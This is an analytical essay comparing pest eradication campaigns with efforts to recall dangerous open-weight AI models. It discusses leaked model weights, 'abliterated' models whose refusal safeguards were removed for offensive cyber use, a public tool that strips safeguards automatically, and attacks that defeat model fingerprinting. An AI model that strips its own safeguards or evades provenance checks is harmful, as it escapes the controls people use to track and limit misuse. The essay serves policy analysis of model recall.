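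In 1938 the invading mosquito caused a malaria epidemic in Brazil. *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil* (Griffing, Tauil and colleagues, 2015) collects estimates of the death toll, one of which is 14,000 in eight months. The Brazilian government and the Rockefeller Foundation then set up a single service with its own funds. It employed about 4,000 people under Fred Soper, the foundation's head in South America. Estimates of the area it had to clear range from 31,000 square kilometres to 54,000, the figure in *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa* (Knols, 2025).

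The service mapped the whole region from the air so that its staff could treat every pool with larvicide. They also sprayed houses and kept a 16-kilometre-wide belt around the mosquito's range free of breeding places. Staff at posts on the outgoing roads fumigated every car, and the service treated trains, boats and planes too. The mosquito got past the barrier at least twice, once when a driver took a back road and once on a fishing boat going up the coast, but teams could deal with a few new colonies. They found the last larvae in November 1940, less than two years after the service began.

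The mosquito was easier to reach than most because it bit people indoors, where staff could spray it, and had few places to breed in the dry season. The arid interior also limited its spread inland to the river valleys. Genetic work on old specimens suggests that it was a related species adapted to dry country, which might never have invaded the wetter regions nearby. Knols nonetheless argues that Africa should copy the Brazilian campaign to fight an Asian mosquito now spreading there, and complains that experts have dismissed the case as too easy. Knols and the experts can both be right, because the dry country made eradication possible, but workers still had to treat the pools.

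#### Pink bollworms in cotton fields

The pink bollworm is a moth whose larvae eat the seeds inside cotton bolls. It reached the southern United States by the 1920s and was costing growers about $32 million a year by the end of the century. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* dates the campaign against it to 1968, when planes began dropping sterile moths over 400,000 hectares in California's San Joaquin Valley to keep the pest from becoming established. In 2002 growers began a larger programme that aimed to eradicate it from every cotton-growing area of the United States and the neighbouring parts of Mexico.

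The programme combined sterile moths with cotton engineered to make a bacterial protein deadly to the larvae. A wild moth that mates with a sterile one has no surviving young, so this method, unlike hunting, works better as its targets get scarcer. Suppose 1,000 wild males compete with 9,000 sterile ones, and the population would otherwise grow fivefold each generation. Only one mating in ten is fertile, so the number of wild males halves to 500. If planes release another 9,000 sterile males, one mating in 19 is fertile, and about 130 wild males remain. After a third release there are about ten, and after a fourth probably none.

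The engineered cotton first reduces the wild population enough for sterile moths dropped from planes to outnumber it. The sterile moths then mate with the few insects that survive the cotton, including any that are resistant to it. *Transgenic cotton and sterile insect releases synergize eradication of pink bollworm* (2021) uses simulations and 21 years of Arizona field data to confirm that the two methods together did more than the sum of their separate effects. The programme released billions of moths and eradicated the pest about a century after it had arrived. Releasing sterile moths does not guarantee eradication by itself. Canadian growers who released them against the codling moth, an apple pest, only managed to suppress it.

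Music companies once tried something similar by flooding file-sharing networks with fake copies of songs. This would be harder with model weights, because downloaders can easily reject fakes by computing a file's checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents, and comparing it with the one that earlier users have published.

#### What the successes had in common

All three pests lived in restricted habitats, even though no sea surrounded them. Coypus needed wetlands, bollworms depended on cotton, and the mosquito needed standing water in dry country, so a team could list the places to treat and work through them. The people who controlled those places also had strong reasons to help, especially the cotton growers, who started the programme and helped direct it.

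Downloaded models clearly fail the second test, because the people who hold them generally want them. They may also lack a restricted habitat, depending on how much hardware they need.

### Attempts to take back downloadable models

Meta announced its first LLaMA large language model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. The largest version had 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights by BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to each other as they download it, so there is no central server to switch off. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the files.

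Meta's takedown requests removed some uploads and links but could not delete the copies on downloaders' machines. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran a quantised LLaMA on a laptop. Other people built derivatives, and converted copies of the original were still on Hugging Face years later. Meta soon lost any reason to continue the requests, because in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

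Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, but still too late to recall it. A team of its researchers published the weights on 15 April 2024 and removed them from the only official source within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten the toxicity test the company required before any release. By then users had copied the files, and they soon uploaded them to Hugging Face again. Commercial services offered the largest version to paying customers. The licence allowed this, because Microsoft had released the model under Apache 2.0, which permits redistribution and is irrevocable by its own terms.

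Runway, a company that makes video and image software, waited far longer. It published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in October 2022, and in late August 2024 it deleted everything it had on Hugging Face, including that model. It gave no reason, though researchers at Stanford had reported the previous December that the data used to train such models included images of child sexual abuse. They had recommended that sites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safeguards where they could. The deletion mainly broke programs that fetched the model from its old address. Volunteers put up a mirror on the same site, and developers switched their programs to it. Thousands of derivatives, many of them on other sites, were unaffected.

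In each of these cases the developer wanted the model back, but in early October 2026 the platform Hugging Face removed a model on its own initiative. It was a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that a user called Audnai had altered and labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration means finding and disabling the small part of a model that governs whether it refuses a request. The danger was plausible, because Anthropic had found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that without its safety training it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

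The removal barely reduced what was available. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another abliterated GLM-5.3 by Audnai on the site in November, open to anyone who accepted its conditions. Audnai was also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, one of the strongest open-weight models. Another user offered a GLM-5.3 derivative and described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for attacks, but the company did not explain why it had removed one and left the others. Anyone can also make a replacement for the deleted version, because the original GLM-5.3 and Heretic, a program that removes safeguards automatically, are both public.

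In 2025, Civitai, a site for image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Users who had saved them uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states flatly that open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. The cases above are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence than they look because nobody in them made a determined attempt at recall. No company sued large numbers of downloaders, and no government ordered cloud firms to search for the files. The cases show that withdrawing a model, even a day after release, does not by itself recall it. The stronger claim, that recall is impossible, has to rest on the requirement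 of reach and on the fact that no authority has a list of the people who downloaded a file by BitTorrent or copied it from a friend's drive.

### The hardware that the largest models need

The best objection to this pessimism is that an authority could watch the data centres able to run the largest models and ignore the copies on everyone else's disks. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model when the Chinese company Moonshot scheduled the weights for release in July. No ordinary laptop can run it, so the places where it can run might be limited, as the bollworm's habitat was.

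A released model's habitat is the hardware that can run it at a useful speed, which requires its weights to fit into the chips' fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, or 2,304 for a server with eight.

| Bits per parameter | Size of 2.8 trillion parameters | H200 servers needed | B300 servers needed |
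|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,600 GB | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2,800 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,400 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 700 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Running Kimi K3 properly at 4 bits, which usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, takes at least one new server or two older ones. Each server costs several hundred thousand dollars.

That rules out most individuals as owners, but it still leaves many possible operators. Nvidia sells data-centre chips by the million, and universities, banks and small cloud companies all have them. Renting an eight-chip server in 2025 cost a few tens of dollars an hour, so a criminal group could have run a model of this size for a day for about the price of a good laptop. Cloud firms don't normally inspect what their customers load. An authority would need to make them do so in every country with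 a sizeable data centre, including the country whose company released the model.

Compression further widens the range of computers that can run these models. After Moonshot released Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters, in July 2025, the software company Unsloth compressed it from about 1,100 gigabytes to 245, or roughly 2 bits per parameter. People could then run it on a single workstation with plenty of ordinary memory, at perhaps five tokens (word fragments) a second. This works because K2 uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Kimi K3 compressed to the same degree would take up just under 700 gigabytes. It would fit across two of the highest-memory desktops Apple sold in 2025, which had 512 gigabytes each and cost about $10,000 apiece.

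The 2-bit version would be slow, and worse than the original because the compression discards a lot of detail. At five tokens a second, it would produce about 430,000 a day. That is plenty for one person's questions, but a single automated agent can use more than that on a long task. A data-centre server, by comparison, may produce thousands of tokens a second for many users at once. An authority that controlled the data centres would therefore prevent anyone from openly running thousands of copies of Kimi K3 as agents, though a patient person with $20,000 could still put questions to one copy.

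Smaller models escape recall altogether. Stokel-Walker lists one collection marketed for attacks that, according to its name, has 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that is less than 18 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. It is less capable than Kimi K3, but small models have tended to catch up with the large models of a year or two before.

The hardware argument also weakens over time. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary portable drive. If an authority stopped all use today, the stored copies would still exist when a desktop computer with 1,500 gigabytes of memory became affordable. The authority would have to keep monitoring data centres, and then ever smaller machines, for as long as the model remained dangerous. So for the largest models, regulating hardware could achieve something close to a recall for a few years, but after that it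 becomes control, with a growing number of machines to monitor.

### Slowing the spread and keeping numbers down

American agencies also turned to control after their mainland eradications failed, though it took them several tries to find a version that worked. They first tried to contain the gypsy moth with a barrier zone along the Hudson River valley, which they maintained from 1923 to 1941. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002) report that the zone did not stop the moth from moving west. After the Second World War, the agencies tried to stop the moth along the same line with the insecticide DDT, and that failed too.

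Since 2000 a national programme called Slow the Spread has had the more modest aim of slowing the moths' advance, according to the U.S. Forest Service. People carry eggs beyond the main population on vehicles and firewood, and the new colonies grow until they merge with it. The programme uses a grid of scent traps just beyond the main population to find these colonies while they are small, then sprays them or confuses the males with artificial scent. This has cut the rate of spread by more than half. Tobin's *Cost Analysis and Biological Ramifications* gives the federal cost as $8 million to $10 million a year between 2000 and 2007, with the states adding another 25%. The spending is expected to continue indefinitely.

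Behind the front, where the pest is everywhere, agencies try area-wide suppression, treating a large block of land together to keep numbers low. USDA-ARS's *Areawide Fire Ant Suppression Final Report* (2010) describes a project in five states that combined two baits with a disease and a parasitic fly from the ant's native range. The project kept ant numbers more than 80% lower for four to five years on about 1,450 hectares, but the ants occupied some 130 million hectares, about 90,000 times that area. The department hoped that ranchers would copy the method and that the flies and the disease would keep spreading on their own.

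Delisting is the closest equivalent to Slow the Spread for models. When a site removes a dangerous model, new users have more trouble finding it. This lowers L, the rate at which copies multiply, but doesn't change r, the share of existing copies removed. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everybody. Delisting therefore deters casual users most. Like the moth programme, it depends on finding new copies before they spread. A site can automatically block exact re-uploads by comparing checksums, but quantising or fine-tuning a model changes its checksum, so somebody has to look for the derivatives.

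Delisting also has to cover most of the big sites. When only Civitai acted, its users moved their models to Hugging Face, much as fire ants move in from an untreated field. A site may not want to delist models, either. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls the safeguards "censorship", and Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusal works inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn about whether abliterated models belong on the platform.

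Refusal by large hosts is closer to area-wide suppression. Most people who use an open-weight model don't download it but pay a company to run it on the company's servers. Suppose 20 such companies generate 95% of a model's output. If all of them drop it, its use falls by 95% almost immediately, although nearly every copy still exists. This would do much more than delisting to limit a model whose harm grows with use, such as one that is good at writing fraudulent messages. However, the companies would have to keep refusing, and a new company could start serving the customers they turned away.

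How much incomplete eradication matters depends on the harm. A rancher with a fifth of the former ants has roughly a fifth of the stings and damaged machinery, so control is worth paying for even if it never ends. The same goes for fraud and spam. But if one copy of a model could give one person decisive help in making a biological weapon, a 95% reduction in use still leaves thousands of people who could get that help, and they may include the few who most want it.

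## Finding the last survivors and declaring success

When searchers stop finding a species, they may have removed it or just missed the few that remain, as Massachusetts learnt when its gypsy moths came back. A recall office would face the same uncertainty once it stopped finding copies of a model on the sites it could search.

### Why the last animals cost the most

Suppose a day's search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any particular animal. While 1,000 animals remain, a team finds about one a day. When ten remain, the next find takes about 100 days, and the last animal takes about 1,000. Removing all 1,000 takes about 7,500 days, and the last ten account for about 2,900 of those days, or 39%.

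Real survivors are harder to find than this, because the animals that are easy to catch die first and the rest, like the goats on Raoul Island, may learn to hide.

An empty trap is also very weak evidence that no animals remain, unless it is close to where a survivor might live. Ecologists often assume that a trap's nightly chance of catching an animal is g × exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the trap's distance from the centre of the animal's range, g is the chance at the centre, and σ depends on how far the animal roams. If g is 10% and σ is 100 metres, a trap at the centre will almost certainly catch the animal within 100 nights. Over the same 100 nights, the chance is 74% for a trap 200 metres away and about 1 in 300 for one 400 metres away.

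### The probability of absence

Ecologists therefore estimate a probability of absence, the chance that no individual remains, given searches that found none. Let p be that probability before the searches begin (the prior), s the chance that one survey finds a survivor if there is one, and n the number of surveys, all of them without a find. Either nothing was there to find, which has probability p, or something was there and every survey missed it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − s)ⁿ. The probability of absence is the first of these divided by their sum:

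p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)ⁿ).

Suppose a team starts with a 50% chance that the species is gone (p = 0.5), and each survey has a 60% chance of detecting survivors if any remain (s = 0.6). The chance that four surveys would all miss them is (1 − s)⁴, or 0.0256, so four surveys that find nothing raise the probability of eradication to about 97.5%. If s is only 0.01, the same four surveys raise it to about 51%, and the team would need 365 of them, one every day for a year, to reach 97.5%.

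| Chance that one survey finds a survivor | After 1 empty survey | After 4 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71% | 97.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 60% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 51% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A team's confidence before the survey that the eradication worked, called the prior, matters as much as the survey itself. In *Invasive species eradication*, Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) imagine two islands that are identical except that bait covered all of one and left large gaps on the other. If equally thorough surveys find no rats on either, people should be more confident that the first is free of rats. A team that starts out 80% confident needs a survey with a 60% chance of detecting any survivors to get above 90%, while a team that starts at 50% needs a survey with a 90% chance. Teams base their priors on expert opinion, the record of similar campaigns or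 simulations of the killing.

The formula assumes that surveys produce no false alarms, that nothing arrives from outside during them, and that s is the chance of finding a single survivor rather than one of many. It also assumes that surveys are independent of one another, which is probably the assumption most likely to fail. If one possible survivor in ten never enters traps, and each survey has a two-thirds chance of catching any of the other nine, the average s is still 0.6. But four empty surveys now give a 90% probability that no animals remain, instead of 97.5%, and no number of further surveys can raise it above 91%. Only a different method can do that, such as a camera or a test for the animal's DNA in water or soil.

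Large areas add another problem, because managers usually clear them one zone at a time. If they declare ten zones clear when they are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are clear is only about 60%. Ramsey and colleagues recommend keeping some cheap surveillance in the finished zones, such as reports from the public. Any survivors there will breed and become easier to notice.

### When to stop looking

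No amount of searching can prove that a species is gone, so managers need a rule for when to stop. Many wait for a set period without a detection. According to Ramsey and colleagues, this is usually two years for an animal pest and three to five for a weed, regardless of how much searching was done. Others stop when the estimated probability of absence passes a threshold, typically 95% or 99%. Japan relied on estimates of this kind before it declared Amami free of mongooses. A threshold makes the risk explicit, but someone still has to choose it, and at 95% about one declaration in 20 will be wrong.

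Managers can also decide when to stop by minimizing the cost of the surveys plus the expected loss from a false declaration. Suppose a survey costs $100,000, a false declaration costs $10 million, the chance that the species is still present before the surveys (p) is 0.5, and the chance that a survey detects it if it is present (s) is 0.6. The total is then lowest after five surveys in a row that find nothing. If a false declaration costs $1 billion, the total is lowest after ten.

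This rule gives an odd result when survivors are very hard to find. With an s of 0.01 and a $10 million mistake, the first survey reduces the expected loss by about $25,000, a quarter of what the survey costs. Managers would save money by not looking, but they would have no grounds for announcing success, since the chance of survivors would still be one in two. Ramsey and colleagues also point out that a false declaration is hard to price when part of the loss is a damaged reputation or a lost species. A false announcement that a dangerous model was gone would be even harder to price.

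### California's medflies

The Mediterranean fruit fly lays its eggs in more than 250 kinds of fruit and vegetables. Trappers first caught it in California in 1975, and they have caught it in most years since. After each outbreak, officials treat the area, wait until three fly generations have passed without a catch, and declare the fly eradicated. Biologists have argued for more than 30 years about whether the later flies are new arrivals or descendants of survivors.

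*From trickle to flood* (Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey, 2013) makes the fullest case that flies survive eradication. It maps catches of 17 species of tropical fruit fly and concludes that at least five, including the medfly, live in California permanently despite more than 250 emergency eradication projects. Inspectors at California's ports made less than 20% of the insect interceptions in the southern states at risk, yet the state's traps caught thousands more flies than those in all the other mainland states combined. If travellers' fruit were the main source, Florida and Texas should have had far more flies.

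Trappers also kept catching flies in the same places. Papadopoulos and colleagues divided the land into squares 14 kilometres across. Once a medfly had been caught in a Los Angeles square, the estimated chance of another catch there was 32% within one year and 64% within ten. The researchers also ran 999 simulations in which flies appeared at random among the squares where any had ever been caught. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced as many repeat catches as the real medfly record for Los Angeles. The researchers acknowledge that this test overstates the case, because squares with more traps or better habitat would produce more repeats anyway.

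Gutierrez, Ponti and Gilioli (2014), in *Comments on the concept of ultra-low, cryptic tropical fruit fly populations*, reply that repeated introductions could produce the same pattern. They ask why an established medfly never built up a measurable population in over 35 years, when the olive fly spread widely through California. Their own model, based on how temperature affects the fly, predicts that medflies could persist on the southern coast but probably not around San Francisco Bay. Yet medflies have been caught there repeatedly. If the model is right, repeat catches can happen without a resident population, and the Los Angeles record is weaker evidence of one than it looks. But they also call the idea of an unseen population "impossible to disprove".

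*Review of surveillance systems for tephritid fruit fly threats* (Kean, Manoukis and Dominiak, 2023) reports that most researchers and authorities favour the new-arrivals explanation. California runs about 95,000 fruit fly traps and moves them every few weeks to sample more than 300,000 properties a year. *Can Polyphagous Invasive Tephritid Pest Populations Escape Detection for Years* (McInnis, Hendrichs and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of 211 fruit fly programmes worldwide, of which only about 7% failed. That figure can't settle the argument, because a programme that left a few undetectable flies behind would presumably count as a success.

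The two sides' underlying disagreement is about s, the chance that the traps catch any given male. Kean and colleagues report an estimate that New Zealand's traps have a 59% chance of catching at least one of the first 100 medfly males in the country. If every male has the same independent chance of being caught, that chance is about 0.9%. At that rate, a population with 30 males in each generation would go undetected through a three-generation wait 45% of the time, so the official rule could easily miss survivors.

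But the same arithmetic counts against the idea that populations stay hidden for decades. At four generations a year, a population of 30 males per generation would have about a 1 in 44,000 chance of escaping the traps for ten years. A population of five males per generation would have about a one in six chance, but only if it neither grew nor died out in that time. These figures are only a rough guide because California's traps differ from New Zealand's, but they suggest that survivors are a better explanation when flies reappear within months than when they reappear after 20 years.

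In one such case, officials lifted a medfly quarantine around Fremont, near San Francisco Bay, on 31 July 2025, after three generations had passed without a catch, according to the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service (APHIS 2025). Nineteen days later a quarantine began in and around nearby San José, where trappers had caught two wild females. The state's agriculture department called the outbreak "new and separate", but its announcement cited no genetic test (CDFA 2025). The department also said it had eradicated every medfly infestation ever detected in California. In July 2026 it declared the San José flies eradicated too, crediting mainly the release of sterile males (CDFA 2026).

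Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish this legal eradication from biological eradication, which leaves no flies at all. Legal eradication is still useful because foreign buyers accept Californian fruit if the traps stay empty. *An agent-based simulation of extirpation of Ceratitis capitata* offers a less arbitrary way to set the waiting period, by simulating how long a small group of flies would last under treatment. A recall office might also find a legal standard convenient, such as a year without a public listing of the model, but it would have to make clear in its announcement that it had established nothing more.

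### Seeds in the soil

A medfly population has to keep breeding to survive, so waiting longer gives the traps more chances to catch flies. Witchweed, however, a parasitic plant that feeds on the roots of maize, sorghum and other crops, can lie dormant as seed. Each plant makes thousands of microscopic seeds, and Plant Health Australia's *Eradication of red witchweed on track* reports that they can survive underground for up to 15 years. An inspector walking through a field can find plants, but s is zero for dormant seeds, so repeating the inspection gives him no more evidence about whether any remain.

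American officials discovered witchweed in a North Carolina cornfield in 1956. By 2011, a joint federal and state programme had cleared over 99% of the more than 432,000 infested acres (175,000 hectares), according to the *Overview and status of the witchweed (striga asiatica) eradication program* (2011). The weed once grew in 38 counties of the Carolinas, by APHIS's count. It was still in seven of them in July 2025, nearly 70 years after its discovery (APHIS's *Witchweed*).

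Even a small infestation can take a decade to eradicate. *Ding dong the witch is (nearly) dead* describes a programme around Mackay, in Queensland, that began in 2015 and planned to finish in June 2025, although only eight neighbouring properties had the weed. The common wait of three to five years before declaring a weed eradicated would be much too short here. If a single plant sets seed unnoticed in the ninth year, the wait has to start again.

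Officials can shorten the wait by injecting ethylene gas into the soil, which makes the seeds sprout when there is no host to feed on, so they die. No comparable signal can expose a model file stored on an offline disk. Waiting doesn't help either, because files don't deteriorate with age as seeds do.

### Which copies a searcher can see

Anyone can search the public listings on Hugging Face and similar sites, and send questions to a model that a company offers to the public. Investigators can also see the internet addresses of computers while they are sharing a file by BitTorrent. For these copies, s may be quite high, though derivatives under new names lower it.

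Rented servers are harder to search, because an authority would need the cloud company to check what its customers are running. On a firm's private servers, a hobbyist's laptop or a disk in a drawer, the chance of detecting a copy (s) is close to zero unless somebody informs on the owner or the police seize the machine for another reason.

These hidden copies limit what any search can establish, just as trap-shy animals do. Suppose an office starts with a 50% probability that no copies survive, and that if any do, there is an even chance that all of them are offline. A perfect search of everything online that found nothing would raise the probability to 67%, and repeating the search would not raise it further.

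A prior of 50% is also far too high for a popular open-weight model. If 10,000 people kept a copy and each independently had a 99.9% chance of deleting it when told to, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, is downloaded over three million times a month. The number of holders is unknown, but it is lower than the number of downloads because one person or program can download a file many times. Casper and colleagues say that researchers find it hard to track how such models spread.

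The recall of a hosted model is much easier to confirm, because s is close to 1 for every copy on the operator's own list. The main remaining risk is an undetected theft. If the operator's security staff think there is a 5% chance that someone took the weights, finding no copies on the operator's servers doesn't change that estimate, and neither does searching public sites if a thief would keep the file private. Confidence that nobody stole a copy has to come from access logs and security that were in place before the recall.

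### Testing where a model came from

A searcher who finds a suspicious model still has to identify it. Checksums can't identify derivatives, so researchers have developed several tests that can. These tests differ mainly in how much access to the model they require.

The most reliable tests of whether one model derives from another compare the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that the units inside a layer can be reordered without changing what the model does. If two models were trained separately, unit 17 in one has no special connection to unit 17 in the other. The test shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the original order resembles the other model more closely than the shuffled orders do. Among the 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, it correctly identified every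 related pair. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units before publishing a derivative, so the paper also presents a version that first matches up units by how they respond. That version still detected derivatives disguised this way.

The tester needs both sets of weights. Those of a model on a download site can simply be downloaded, but a company that serves a model from its own machines doesn't have to hand over its weights.

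Other tests need only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were real derivatives. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, making it far smaller than the models that would most worry a recall office.

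Developers can do better if they recorded the order of the model's training data. A model retains recent material slightly better, and its derivatives inherit this pattern. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested more than 40 fine-tuned derivatives for it. In all but six, the match was so close that an unrelated model would produce it at most about once in 100 million tries. The test requires measuring the probability that the suspect model assigns to particular passages, which many commercial services don't allow. They could also identify a model from a few hundred tokens of its text, but this required retraining the last stage of the original several times.

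Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give secret replies to secret prompts. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably worse, and the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. But later that year, Nasery and other colleagues completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes by acting as a dishonest host who alters the model or its answers. A careless re-uploader would probably leave the fingerprint in place, but someone trying to evade a recall might defeat it.

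Even a good test makes many mistakes when an office runs it on every model. Suppose a site hosts a million models, 1,000 of which are derivatives of the recalled one, and the test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models. It would find 850 derivatives, miss 150 and wrongly flag almost 10,000 models. The office could test models' answers first, then compare the weights of flagged models where it can download them. That would clear most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the 150 derivatives the test missed.

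A recall office could draw a firmer conclusion from a new find than California's entomologists can. New medflies may have arrived from Hawaii, but a copy or derivative of a recalled model can only come from a copy that survived, so if the tests link a new upload to the old weights, the recall was incomplete. However, all of these tests need a suspect model to examine. Casper and colleagues still counted provenance and forensics among the field's open technical problems in March 2026, and even solving them would not help anyone find a copy on an offline disk.

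### Whether unused copies matter

A critic could reasonably object that a file on a disk harms nobody, and that an office that ended all use of a model would have completed its recall even if thousands of people still had the file. Many of them would forget about it, lose the disk or move on to a newer model. On this view, searching for unused copies wastes money and intrudes into people's homes.

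A dormant copy of a model does no harm while it sits unused, but its owner can put it back into use at any time. Reading a 140-gigabyte file from an ordinary disk takes about 25 minutes, and with suitable hardware the model is then as capable as it was on the day of the recall. Dormant witchweed seeds don't damage crops either, but officials keep watching the field because one plant can restart the infestation. They can stop once the seeds are too old to sprout, whereas model files have no comparable age limit.

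How much dormant copies matter depends on whether anyone would notice their revival in time. Investigators have a fair chance of catching large-scale fraud early, because it needs servers and leaves victims. For that threat, the office could leave dormant copies alone as long as it kept looking for new use. But someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could get it in a few private sessions on their own computer. The office would have no sign of those sessions, so its estimate that nobody was using the model would be no better than its guess about who still had the file.

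## Reinvasion, and replacement by equivalent models

A team can kill every animal in an area and still fail if others later arrive by walking, swimming or stowing away. The 88% success rate that Spatz and colleagues report for island eradications leaves out 167 successes that reinvasion later undid. If success means removing the animals for good, those count as failures along with the other 146, and the success rate falls to 77.5% (1,081 of 1,394 attempts).

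| Animals | Times cleared | Later reinvaded | Share reinvaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 680 | 135 | 20% |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Mice | 58 | 7 | 12% |
| Cats | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 154 | 4 | 3% |
| Rabbits and hares | 75 | 1 | 1% |
| All species in the database | 1,248 | 167 | 13% |

Rats account for most of the reinvasions. They swim well and travel on boats, whereas goats usually return only if people bring them. If reinvasions count as failures, the success rate of rat eradications drops from 88% to 72%, while the rate for goats and their relatives hardly changes.

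These shares are approximate. Reinvasion takes time, so animals will presumably return to some of the recently cleared islands. On the other hand, without a DNA comparison like the one on Henderson Island, a team may mistake survivors for new arrivals and record a failed eradication as a reinvasion.

### The screwworm barrier

Governments kept the New World screwworm out of most of North America for decades, but it returned to much of that area in under four years. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat living flesh. Mastrangelo and Welch (2012) report in *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (area-wide integrated pest management) that a female lays up to 450 eggs at a time on the edge of a wound, and that a few infestations can kill a full-grown cow. A female screwworm normally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, she has no young.

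In 1950 two American government scientists found that X-rays could sterilise screwworm flies without making the males worse at competing for mates. Their colleagues released sterilised flies on Sanibel Island, four kilometres off Florida, and after eight weeks every egg mass they collected from wounded goats was sterile. Yet they never cleared the island, because fertile flies kept arriving from the mainland. In 1954 they moved to Curaçao, a Caribbean island much further from the nearest coast, and eradicated the fly in 14 weeks, though even Curaçao needed a second eradication in 1977.

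The same method then worked on the mainland. A campaign in the southeastern United States ran from 1957 to 1959 and cost $10 million, half of what the fly cost livestock owners there every year. A second campaign began in Texas in 1962. Mastrangelo and Welch give 1966 as the year the whole country was free of the fly. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) doesn't count Texas as free until 1982, and *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* dates the last locally acquired case in the Southwest to the same year.

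The delay was due to flies crossing the border from Mexico, which planes had to stop by dropping sterile flies along 2,400 kilometres of frontier. In 1972 the two governments agreed to push the fly back to the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in southern Mexico, which is only 190 kilometres wide. The campaign reached the isthmus in 1984. By then further studies had favoured a barrier between the Panama Canal and Colombia, which would need 40 million sterile flies a week instead of 150 million, so the campaign continued south. Mexico declared itself free of the fly in 1991, Guatemala and Belize in 1994, and Panama in 2006.

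Nobody tried to eradicate the fly from South America, so the barrier had to be permanent. Planes released sterile flies every week over about 30,000 square kilometres of eastern Panama, around the roadless forest of the Darién Gap. From 2012 the US government spent roughly $20 million a year on the barrier. Mastrangelo and Welch estimated that the whole campaign was by then worth over $1 billion a year to livestock producers in the United States, Mexico and Central America.

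#### How the barrier failed

After the eradication succeeded, the reserves looked unnecessary. The Texas plant that bred sterile flies closed in 1982. The Mexican plant at Tuxtla Gutiérrez, which could produce 500 million flies a week, closed in 2012, mainly to save money, leaving only the plant in Panama. The American budget paid for 20 million flies a week, half the number the earlier studies had recommended, although those studies may have assumed a larger barrier zone.

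In 2022 inspectors found 621 cases in the zone, the most since 2006. The Panama plant raised its output to 24 million sterile flies a week, and for a month new cases fell. But from January 2023 the fly spread beyond the barrier. According to the Congressional Research Service, no government or international body has publicly explained why. The US Department of Agriculture has pointed to poorer supplies for breeding the flies, farmers who did not know how to treat wounds, and a herd in Darién that had doubled in size since 2006. Some researchers suspect that the sterile flies had become worse at competing for mates after many generations in captivity. Several of these explanations could be true, and releasing more flies might not have solved all of these problems.

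Panama declared an emergency in July 2023. Within about a year the fly reached Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala, as *Of cattle and humans* recounts, and by November 2024 it was in southern Mexico. The US government stopped imports of Mexican cattle, but on 3 June 2026 it confirmed a case in a calf in Zavala County, Texas. It had taken 49 years to drive the fly from Florida to Panama, but the fly returned to the United States in less than three and a half, probably helped by people moving infested cattle.

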